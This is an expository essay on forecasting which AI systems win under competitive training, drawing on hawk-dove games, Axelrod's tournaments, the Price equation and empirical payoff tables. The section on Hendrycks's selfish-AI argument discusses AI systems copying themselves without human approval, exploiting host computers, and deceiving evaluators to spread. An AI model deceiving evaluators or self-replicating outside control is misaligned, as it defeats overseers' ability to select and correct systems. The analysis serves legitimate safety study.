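# Using game theory and mechanism design to forecast which AI systems win out under competitive training

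## What is being forecast and the ideas it draws on

Competitive training is any process in which developers, users or an algorithm keep, copy or reinforce AI systems according to how well they do against alternatives. Forecasting its outcome means predicting which systems or behaviours will be common after it has run for a long time. Game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own, offers models for making such predictions. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, starts instead from a desired result and looks for rules that would bring it about. Both fields are older than modern AI, and much of the theory below comes from biologists trying to explain why animals fight so little.

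### Four kinds of competition

People use the phrase "training by competition" for at least four things, and a model that suits one of them can mislead about another.

Self-play trains a system against current or past versions of itself. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a negotiation game. Training made a side's moves more likely when it did better than that side usually does. Both sides shared the same weights, so the opponent improved as the model did. A small open model trained this way rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on a set of eight reasoning tests, although the games contained none of the test material. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the games too, producing 26 new ones. They expanded these and the three SPIRAL games into 336 variants.

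Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it scores well on a reward signal, so behaviours compete inside a single model even without an opponent. A well-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason at length from rewards for correct answers. In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training algorithm pushes each answer's probability up or down according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose one answer in four is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. This method can overlap with training against an opponent. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both writes the questions and answers each of them several times, and training adjusts it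 in both roles.

Selection can also act on a population of separate systems. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and rewrite small programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, they searched for a new program that could beat all the earlier champions. A single round against a single opponent produced brittle specialists, each of which beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Over many rounds, the champions became more general, and champions from independent runs came to behave more alike. This convergence is encouraging for forecasting because it means that luck alone doesn't determine which programs win.

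Finally, products and model families compete for users and for capacity on the processors that run them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led it at some point in 2025. The ten leading models in December had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. Losing customers does not change a model's weights, but it affects which models companies keep offering and what they build next. A model's closest rival may be its own successor. For example, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took their users mainly from older versions.

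### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game has players, a list of strategies open to each, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for acting. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) treats a strategy as a program that takes the record of past moves as input and outputs the next move. For an AI system, the strategy is the behaviour it has learned. A payoff is the number a strategy earns against given opponents, such as a win rate, a profit or a training reward.

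A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action in a given situation, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Matching pennies shows why randomising can help. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the other can predict will lose, so each does best to show heads with probability one half. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The games in SPIRAL are zero-sum too. A model's results against itself therefore cannot measure its progress in training, because, as Li and colleagues note, they average zero across both sides however good the model becomes.

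A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash defined it in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may mix, or choose among their strategies at random. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which of them players will reach, or whether they will reach any.

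Nash equilibrium is too weak a concept for populations, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows. Two players of strategy A earn 2 each when they meet, and every other pairing earns both players 1. A population that plays only B is at a Nash equilibrium, because a lone newcomer playing A also earns 1 and so gains nothing. But the newcomer loses nothing either, and once a second A player appears and the two meet, they earn 2 each and A spreads.

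An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(x, y) for the payoff to strategy x against strategy y. Then S is evolutionarily stable if every alternative M meets one of two conditions:

- E(S, S) > E(M, S), so that M does worse against the common strategy than that strategy does against itself; or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M), so that M does equally well against the common strategy but loses ground when copies of M start to meet.

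Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but the converse is false, and some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) cautions that a strategy can be shown to be stable only against a specified list of alternatives. This limit is very important for AI because a design that nobody listed may still displace one that was shown to be stable.

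### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the standard example in 1973. Two animals compete for a prize, here worth 4. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured, and the injured animal loses 6. A dove displays but retreats if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, which averages −1. Two doves share the prize.

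| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk then earns −1 × p + 4 × (1 − p), or 4 − 5p, and a dove earns 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − 2p. When only 1% of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 3.95 and a dove earns 1.98, so the hawks' share rises. When nearly everyone is a hawk, doves do better because they stay out of fights. The payoffs are equal where 4 − 5p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 2/3. In general, the hawks' share settles at the value of the prize divided by the harm from injury, as long as the harm is greater than the value of the prize.

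The mix is also evolutionarily stable. Against mutants that play hawk with any probability q other than 2/3, the two-thirds strategy earns 3(2/3 − q)² more than the mutants earn against each other, which is always positive.

Everybody earns 2/3 at the stable mix, but would earn 2 in a population of doves. The average payoff is 2 − 3p², so it falls as the hawks' share, p, rises. Selection still drives that share up to two-thirds, because a strategy's growth depends on how much more it earns than the other strategies present at the time, not on how the whole mix compares with some other mix. A forecast that a behaviour will win out therefore does not imply that it is good for users, developers or even the systems that show it.

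The same arithmetic fits a population in which two-thirds of the animals are hawks for life and one in which all the animals are alike and each fights two times out of three. In AI, the first would correspond to a field with two kinds of model, and the second to a single model whose outputs vary.

The result also depends on what the contestants can observe. Suppose each can tell which of them arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker show that "fight if you were first, retreat if you were second" is then stable, and so is the reverse rule, while the two-thirds mix no longer is. Nobody gets hurt under either convention. If each animal is first half the time, the average payoff is 2, three times what it was under the mix, even though arriving first has no bearing on strength or on the value of the prize. Theory alone does not determine which convention will take hold.

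### The prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are these:

| | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 3 | 0 |
| A defector earns | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

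When a game is repeated, a strategy can respond to what the other player did before. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and from then on copies the other player's last move. It became famous through two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who recalls in *How to Promote Cooperation* that he got the idea for them from computer chess. Fourteen experts submitted programs to the first, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points a match; constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600. Tit-for-tat won again in the second tournament, which had 63 programs. The entrants knew the first tournament's result but not how long the matches would last.

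Tit-for-tat's victories were narrower than their fame suggests, because they depended on how the tournaments were scored and organized. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, and it won on total points. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that it would have come last if strategies had been ranked by the number of opponents they beat. They also used the first tournament's scores to test a two-stage format, in which the strategies were split into three groups of five and the group winners met in a final. Across all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, and the original runner-up won 30%.

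Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 1980s programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. In a field of 272 strategies, eleven of the top sixteen were programs trained by an optimisation algorithm, and no entry from the original tournament finished above sixteenth. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random in the original field, tit-for-tat fell below tenth place. Its success therefore depended on the field of rivals and the scoring rule, and a forecaster who expected it to win in another field would probably have been wrong.

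### From animal contests to machine learning

The biological line begins in 1930, when the geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. Whichever sex is rarer leaves more grandchildren per head, so selection pushes the ratio back towards equality. Fitness in this case depends on what the rest of the population is doing, and Maynard Smith and Price turned that observation into a general method. Classical game theory had assumed rational players, but in their version "natural selection replaces reason", as Maynard Smith (1989) put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*. The theory can therefore be used for AI training without assuming that a system understands the game it is in. Axelrod then worked with the biologist William Hamilton to apply the tournament results to evolutionary biology.

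Machine learning developed similar ideas independently. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, through OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, to today's language models. Biology and computer science also arrived at related mathematics. The replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, came from biology. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) identifies its step-by-step counterpart as multiplicative weights, a learning rule that computer scientists had studied for other reasons.

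### What mechanism design asks

In mechanism design, a designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it when participants pursue their own payoffs and may know things the designer does not. Auctions are the classic application. In the hawk-dove game, suppose a designer can double the cost of injury from 6 to 12. The hawks' share falls from two-thirds to one-third, and fights between hawks drop from four contests in nine to one in nine. Everyone's payoff rises from 2/3 to 4/3, because the harsher penalty prevents more harm than it adds. In AI training, the designer's choices include the reward, the opponents and the rule that decides which models to keep.

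### What a forecast must specify

A forecast needs more than a payoff table. The forecaster must name the competitors, which may be answers inside one model, programs in a population or products in a market. The list must include the alternatives that could plausibly arise, since adding a strategy that depends on who came first was enough to overturn the two-thirds mix. The forecaster must also define what counts as payoff, because Axelrod's programs rank very differently by points than by matches won.

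The forecast also depends on the rule by which each program's share of the population changes, including who meets whom. In a large population that mixes at random, defectors in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma always earn more than cooperators and take over. If every program met only copies of itself, cooperators would earn 3 and defectors 1, so cooperators would take over with the same payoffs. Self-play, in which a model faces itself, is closer to the second case than standard theory assumes.

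The remaining item is the time horizon. While hawks are still at 1%, the hawk-dove population is peaceful and its average payoff is close to 2, so an observer would learn little about where it is heading. On OpenRouter, by contrast, leading models are replaced within months, too soon for the market to reach a long-run outcome with those models. A long-run forecast for such a market has to be about something that outlasts the individual model, such as a company's product line or a trait that carries over from one version to the next.

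## Deciding what competes and what counts as success

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, releases it as a coding assistant, and replaces it with a retrained version six months later. At least four kinds of thing have competed. Inside the model, a reasoning pattern such as writing tests before code competed with other ways of earning reward. Snapshots of the model's weights, saved at different points in training, competed to be the one the company released. The assistant then competed with other products for customers, and the line of versions competed with other companies' lines for money, data and processors. A forecaster has to choose one of these units before calculating anything, because a trait can become more common among one kind and less common among another.

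### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection to occur. The members of a population must vary, some variants must survive and multiply faster than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich apply these conditions to AI. The conditions don't require genes or living things, so a forecaster can check whether each unit meets them.

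| Unit | Variation | Inheritance | Differential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning pattern | The model's answers differ | Training makes similar answers more likely | Some patterns earn more reward |
| Snapshot | Only if the developer saves several | Copies are exact | Only if scores decide which snapshots survive |
| Product | Rivals differ in quality, price and manner | Weak, and partly through imitation by rivals | Customers choose |
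| Line of successors | Few lines exist | New versions reuse data, code and methods | Lines gain or lose users and funding |

Reasoning patterns meet the conditions most fully, because a training run scores a great many answers. But the patterns all share one set of weights, so an update that strengthens careful checking in mathematics may also change how the model writes emails. A pattern can therefore spread without being rewarded itself.

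Exact copying makes snapshots easy to track, but it adds no variation. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because, although some spread faster than others, they don't mutate. A contest among ten snapshots can produce nothing better than the best of the ten unless someone trains or rewrites the winner further, as happened with the Core War programs.

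Companies borrow from one another, so a product can inherit features from several others, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection then explains less. "Assistants will come to have this feature" may therefore be a safer prediction than "this assistant will win", because the losers can copy the feature.

Lines of successors last longest, which suits a long-run forecast, but there are only a handful of them. Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, warns that equations for population shares can fail when a few units dominate or a shock hits them all. With so few lines, one failed training run or merger could matter more than a steady difference in fitness.

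### From a score to fitness

A score influences future systems only through a rule that turns it into copies, training updates or customers. The same payoffs can therefore produce very different fitnesses under different rules. Suppose two models score 51% and 49% on a test. If their developer keeps only the better one, all the successors come from that model. If the developer instead divides processors between them in proportion to their scores, they get 51% and 49% of the processors.

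The forecaster also has to define fitness before seeing which systems survive. Farzulla points out that calling the survivors "fit" afterwards makes the explanation circular. He asks modellers to state at the start what the types are, how fast each grows and how one type turns into another. The last of these can matter more than the other two. In one of Farzulla's examples, 1% of new units are type 1 and 99% are type 2, whatever their parents were, so type 1 ends up with 1% of the population however fit it is. Something similar could happen to a company that always built on its most candid model, if its final round of training made 99 of every 100 versions flatter their users.

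### The Price equation

George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on the hawk-dove game, also published an equation that separates these two influences on a trait. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it on the way to a model of AI systems that design their own successors. Let z be a design's value on some trait, f its fitness and F the population's average fitness. From one round to the next:

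change in the average of z = Cov(f/F, z) + E(z′ − z)

The covariance measures the extent to which designs with more of the trait also have above-average fitness. In the other term, z′ is the trait's average value among a design's copies, so z′ − z is the change in the trait from copying. E is the average of this change across designs, weighted by their shares after selection.

In this example with three designs, only C has the trait. C has z = 1 and the other two have z = 0, so the average of z is the share with the trait.

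| Design | Share | Fitness | Has the trait | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | No | 0.42 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | No | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | Yes | 0.33 |

Average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Each design's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by 1.2, so C's new share is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. If copying is perfect, the trait's frequency rises from 0.20 to 0.33, so the covariance term is 0.13. If a tenth of C's copies lose the trait, the copying term is 0.33 × (−0.1), or about −0.03, and the frequency rises only to 0.30.

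Small losses matter more over many rounds. Suppose the trait causes C's advantage, so copies without it fall back to a fitness of 1. If a tenth of copies lose the trait each round, the trait's share levels off at 0.80. If half lose it, the share drops to 0.17 in the first round and keeps falling towards zero, even though designs with the trait are twice as fit as the rest. A behaviour that one stage of training rewards can disappear in this way if the next stage tends to erase it.

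Forecasting the next round of competition with the Price equation requires knowing the fitnesses in advance, from measurement or from a theory of the game, and knowing whether they will stay the same. The equation alone can't supply them, because fitness in it means the growth that took place, so it holds for any set of numbers. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls the equation's various forms "simply notational descriptions for change".

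The covariance also does not show whether the trait caused a design to spread. Design C may have spread because it is cheap to run, and just happened to have the trait, say a habit of giving long answers. In that case, a rival that added long answers to an expensive design would gain nothing.

A famous special case treats fitness itself as the trait. If copying is perfect, average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the example that is 0.16/1.2, which takes the average from 1.2 to 1.33. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection is a version of this result. Harris shows that the rise is no longer guaranteed once copying introduces enough change. The guarantee also requires each design's fitness to stay fixed, which is not true in most games. For example, everyone's payoff falls as hawks spread among doves.

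The equation applies to a single model as well as a population. Frank shows that when variants cluster closely around one set of parameters, the population formula becomes the gradient updates that train neural networks. Trait Selection Decomposition is a related way of accounting for how traits spread during reinforcement learning.

### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The argument has four premises:

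1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread faster than others.
2. Competition will weaken human control over which systems spread. Companies and armed forces that refuse to hand decisions to capable AI will lose to those that do.
3. Selection usually favours selfish traits. A system that breaks rules when it can get away with it has every option an obedient system has, plus some more.
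4. What makes animals cooperate will not protect people. AI systems are not our kin, and once they are far more capable than we are, they will gain little by trading favours with us.

It follows, on this view, that careful developers cannot solve the problem alone, because less careful ones will build systems that displace theirs.

The opening premise is easy to accept, but it establishes little, because Lewontin's conditions also hold for breeds of sheep. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which in the Price equation's terms is that selfishness and fitness covary positively. Whether they do depends on who or what does the selecting.

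### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this point, accusing Hendrycks of moving between two meanings of "natural selection". The conditions he shows that AI meets are broad enough to include deliberate breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody planned. Dog breeders made many breeds gentle and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from mating.

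Their test of domestication is control over reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated because people decide which ones to build. People at OpenAI chose to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

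Competition between companies might still push breeders towards results that none of them want. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer as competitive industries. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy, so safety was part of an airline's fitness. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because AI has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand it less well. A model that misleads its users may also go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash.

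Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about one case. They would expect selfish systems to evolve if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, a scenario they call "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry argues more generally in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection alone does not imply selfishness.

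### What would decide between them

A forecast depends partly on how much AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite tests in which systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They say that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to take over, the copies would have to survive outside human control, vary, and multiply for many rounds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess how close a deployment is to that point by examining both the model and the whole system around it.

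We also need to find out whether the people selecting AI systems can see which traits they are selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which can hide rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for and fake it. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that does, and object that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. Boudry adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future spread does not depend on deceiving them.

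This last claim seems too strong. If a company trains its next version on users' ratings, an answer that misleads a user into giving a high rating affects what spreads, even if the system had no selfish motive beforehand.

Suppose that deceptive models score better and leave 1.2 successors for every one that an honest model leaves, but leave none if evaluators catch them. Deception then becomes less common only if evaluators catch more than one deceptive model in six. If deception doubles the number of successors, they must catch more than half. AI development resembles the breeding of gentle dogs only when evaluators catch enough deceptive models. Otherwise, people can fully control reproduction and still breed the trait that worried Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection need not produce selfishness, but they do not show that evaluators will keep catching enough deceptive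 models to prevent it.

### Individuals and groups

The traits discussed so far help or harm the systems that carry them. Some traits also affect other systems around them, and for these the choice of which unit competes can reverse the forecast. For example, two companies might each run 100 AI agents, some of which write up their solutions so that colleagues can reuse them. If a fraction p of a company's agents do this, an agent that doesn't has a fitness of 1 + 2p, and one that does has 0.2 less because of the effort.

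| | Company A | Company B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Fitness of a sharer | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Fitness of a non-sharer | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Sharers after one round | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 | 57% |

Sharing becomes less common inside both companies, falling from 80% to 79% in A and from 20% to 18% in B. But it rises from 50% to 57% overall because company A grows faster. The Price equation can separate these two effects if applied first to the groups and then to the members of each group. Frank also covers this recursive use. Here the difference in growth between the companies adds 8.5 percentage points, and competition within them subtracts 1.7.

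The gain would not last if the companies stayed isolated, because almost all agents would eventually belong to company A, where sharing shrinks every round. For group selection to maintain a trait, something has to keep renewing the differences between groups or let successful groups' habits spread to other groups.

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, built a model of the second kind, in which the competing units are ways of using AI in creative work. Some people use AI as a complement, taking suggestions but producing the work themselves, and others use it as a substitute that produces most of the work. In each generation, people try to learn from the most skilled person they can find. They usually fall short, but their results vary and a few surpass the person they copied. AI reduces both the average shortfall and the variation,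 and using it as a substitute reduces both more than using it as a complement.

In one comparison, complementary use cut the shortfall by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitution cut both by 50%. Populations that used substitution did better at first, but after 18 generations the complement users overtook them because their greater variation had produced better people to learn from.

That long-run advantage does not help complement users when everyone mixes freely. People in the model tend to copy the methods of those who are currently more skilled than they are, and substitution gives the higher average skill in every generation. When Zhong and colleagues put the payoffs into the replicator equation, substitution was the only strategy that survived. Changing the learning parameters affected only how quickly this happened.

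They then divided 1,000 people into three groups, one with no AI use, one where 10% began as complement users and one where 10% began as substitute users. In a run where 85% of encounters were within people's own groups, complementary use spread to all three. The boundaries gave the complement group time to build an advantage before substitute use could spread into it, and the other groups then learned from its success. In a wider set of runs with different settings, this spread required stronger boundaries, with more than about 90% of encounters inside the group. The model is abstract, and they acknowledge that it lacks strong empirical validation, so these percentages should not be applied to real workplaces.

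The right unit to compare still depends on who copies from whom. If AI companies quickly adopt whatever scores best at any rival, the boundaries between them are weak, and a forecaster should compare individual models on their immediate results. If each company mostly builds on its own earlier versions, a trait that slightly worsens results now but improves them several versions later has a better chance, and the forecaster should follow each company's line of successive models.

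## Measuring how the systems fare against one another

A forecaster has to estimate the payoffs between AI models by having them play each other, because nobody can work out from two models' weights how often one will beat the other in a negotiation. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, the rules fix every payoff, so the forecaster can fill in the payoff table without observing any play.

### Building the payoff table

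Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a procedure for doing this. William Walsh and colleagues argued for it in 2002, in a paper on pricing and bidding programs, and Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed it further. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the methods that have grown up since. The full procedure is a loop:

1. List the systems that might compete.
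2. Play every pair many times and enter the average results in a table.
3. Solve the table, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new system to do as well as possible against that solution.
5. If the new system beats the solution, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the list starts with rock alone. The solution is rock, and the best reply to it is paper. With both on the list, the solution is paper, and the best reply is scissors. With all three, the solution is to play each a third of the time, which nothing beats, so the loop ends. A forecaster who ran out of money after adding paper would have predicted that paper wins.

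Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced this loop in 2003 as the "double oracle" method, where an oracle is any procedure that supplies a best reply. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning as the oracle so the loop could run on games too large to search completely. They called the result policy-space response oracles ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in reinforcement learning). *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write the replies as readable code.

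The new system can train against opponents other than the equilibrium. Training against only the latest system on the list is self-play, and training against all the earlier systems equally is fictitious play, a method from 1951. Lanctot and colleagues worried that systems trained against an equilibrium would be too specialised, so they gave every earlier system at least a small chance of being the opponent. According to Wellman and colleagues, nobody yet knows which training target is best for a given game.

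The loop is certain to reach an equilibrium only under strict conditions. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games. They also assume a perfect oracle, which always finds a winning reply if one exists. When reinforcement learning fails to find one, there may be none, or the training may have been too short or started in the wrong place.

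Results also depend on which training runs the agents come from. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a small maze, repeated the training with only the random seed changed, and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, the average reward fell from 30.4 for agents that had trained together to 20.0 for agents that had not, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the loss was 63% and 72%. A version of their method, which trains each agent against a mixture of others, cut these losses to between 5% and 15%. In a game of gathering apples, where coordination hardly matters, there was almost no loss even without this method. A payoff table for a game like laser tag should therefore include agents from several runs. Otherwise, its scores will reflect habits that two training partners happened to share.

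### How many games are enough

Suppose system A wins 55 of its 100 games against system B. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured win rate and the true one, is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or 5 percentage points. The true rate could easily be between 45% and 65%, so the forecaster does not know which system is better. If A wins 550 of 1,000 games, the standard error falls to 1.6 points and the range narrows to about 52–58%. Twenty systems make 190 pairings, so playing 1,000 games per pairing takes 190,000 games.

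Errors also accumulate as the number of pairings grows. If the stronger system's true win rate were 55% in all 190 pairings of twenty systems, then 100 games per pairing would show the weaker system ahead in about 13% of them, or some 25 pairings. With 1,000 games each, the expected number is below one. Games with more players make the problem worse because there are more line-ups to test. Twenty systems can fill four seats in 8,855 ways, ignoring seat order and allowing a system to fill more than one seat.

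Reversing the result of a single pairing can change the whole forecast. Suppose A beats B in 60 games out of 100, B beats C in 60, and A beats C in 51. A beats both of the others, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to use A. If two of the 300 games, both between A and C, had gone the other way, C would lead A by 51 to 49. A would then beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, and the equilibrium would be about 48% A, 48% C and 5% B.

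Wellman and colleagues describe a similar problem in a simulated auction with three bidders and 27 combinations of pure strategies. They generated 100 random versions of the auction and looked for approximate equilibria in each. With 100 samples per combination, they found many equilibria that did not exist in the true game. These false equilibria steadily disappeared as they raised the number of samples per combination to 1,000.

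There is a formula for the number of games that rules out large errors everywhere at once. To have every one of K win rates within ε of the truth, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to play

m ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

games per pairing. For 190 pairings, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,800 games per pairing and 340,000 in all. No participant could then gain more than 10 points by abandoning an equilibrium of the measured table.

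That guarantee is less useful to a forecaster than it looks, because it limits payoffs but not population shares. If A actually has the 51% win rate against C, someone who wrongly plays the 48-5-48 mix could gain less than one point by switching to A. The mistake is trivial for a player, but a forecaster who makes it would predict that A ends up with half the population when it actually takes over, since selection can turn a small steady advantage into complete dominance.

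A less demanding check is the bootstrap. The forecaster draws new sets of results at random from the games already played, with repeats allowed, and rebuilds the table from each set. In one auction with only 20 samples per entry, the general formulas allowed payoff errors of up to 5.6. With the bootstrap, the estimated maximum gain from departing from the measured equilibrium was 0.72, and the true figure was 0.01. The forecaster can also apply this method to shares. In the example above, C would come out ahead of A in about 38% of the redrawn tables, so a sound forecast would give both outcomes.

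Researchers can also learn more from each game. In a simulated supply-chain contest, one run took seven hours of processor time, and much of the variation in profits came from chance differences in customer demand. Adjusting the results for demand reduced the number of runs needed by up to half. Researchers can also stop sampling pairings that are unlikely to affect the equilibrium and use those games for close contests between likely survivors.

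### Why one rating is not enough

Many people would give each system a single number instead of using the table. The best-known method is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In suitable units, a system rated r beats one rated s with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r − s)). Odds therefore multiply, so if A beats B three times for each loss, and B does the same to C, then A must beat C nine times for each loss.

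Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. By symmetry, all three get the same rating, so the predicted win rate for every match is 50%, which is off by 20 percentage points. Playing more games would not reduce the error, because it comes from the rating formula.

Elo can mislead even without a cycle. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) studied three-player games of the following kind. A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. B wins 70% of its games overall and A only 55%, so B gets the higher rating despite usually losing to A. That rating depends on B playing C often enough. If selection removes C, the ratings still favor B, but A wins most of the remaining games.

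*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that Elo orders pairs of players well when there are few games, although its overall ranking may be inconsistent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that Elo scores for language models depend on the order of the comparisons, since recent ones count for more. The Bradley-Terry model, a common alternative, weighs all comparisons equally but still assumes that there are no cycles.

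When a language model decides who won, the cycles may come from the judge. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) consistently finds that such judges often prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that weaker judges do this more. A forecaster who sees a cycle should repeat the comparisons with a different judge. But if training uses the original judge's verdicts as rewards, the cycle is part of the game whatever its cause.

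### Separating the ranked part from the cyclic part

Most real games have both a ranked part and a cyclic part. One way to separate them is the Hodge decomposition, which *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses to study Elo. It starts from each system's average lead, where a lead is the win rate against an opponent minus 50, in percentage points. Suppose A leads B by 10, B leads C by 10 and C leads A by 4. Counting zero for a match against itself, A's average lead is (10 − 4 + 0)/3, or 2. B's is 0 and C's is −2. The differences between these averages make up the ranked part, and what remains of each lead is cyclic.

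| Pair | Measured lead | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B over C | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| C over A | 4 | −4 | 8 |

System A does best on average, but a cycle of strength 8 accounts for most of the results in this table. A league table would show the systems' ranking but not the cycle.

Disc games are another way to split the payoffs. Each system gets two coordinates, u and v, on a plane. System i then beats system j with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), where x = uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If every v is 1, this is Elo. If three systems are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, each beats the next with a probability of about 70%, which is the cycle that Elo could not represent. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, leaving aside borderline cases, a disc game is entirely cyclic if the points surround the origin and entirely ranked if they do not. They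 also prove that any table of win rates is a combination of disc games, at most one of which is ranked.

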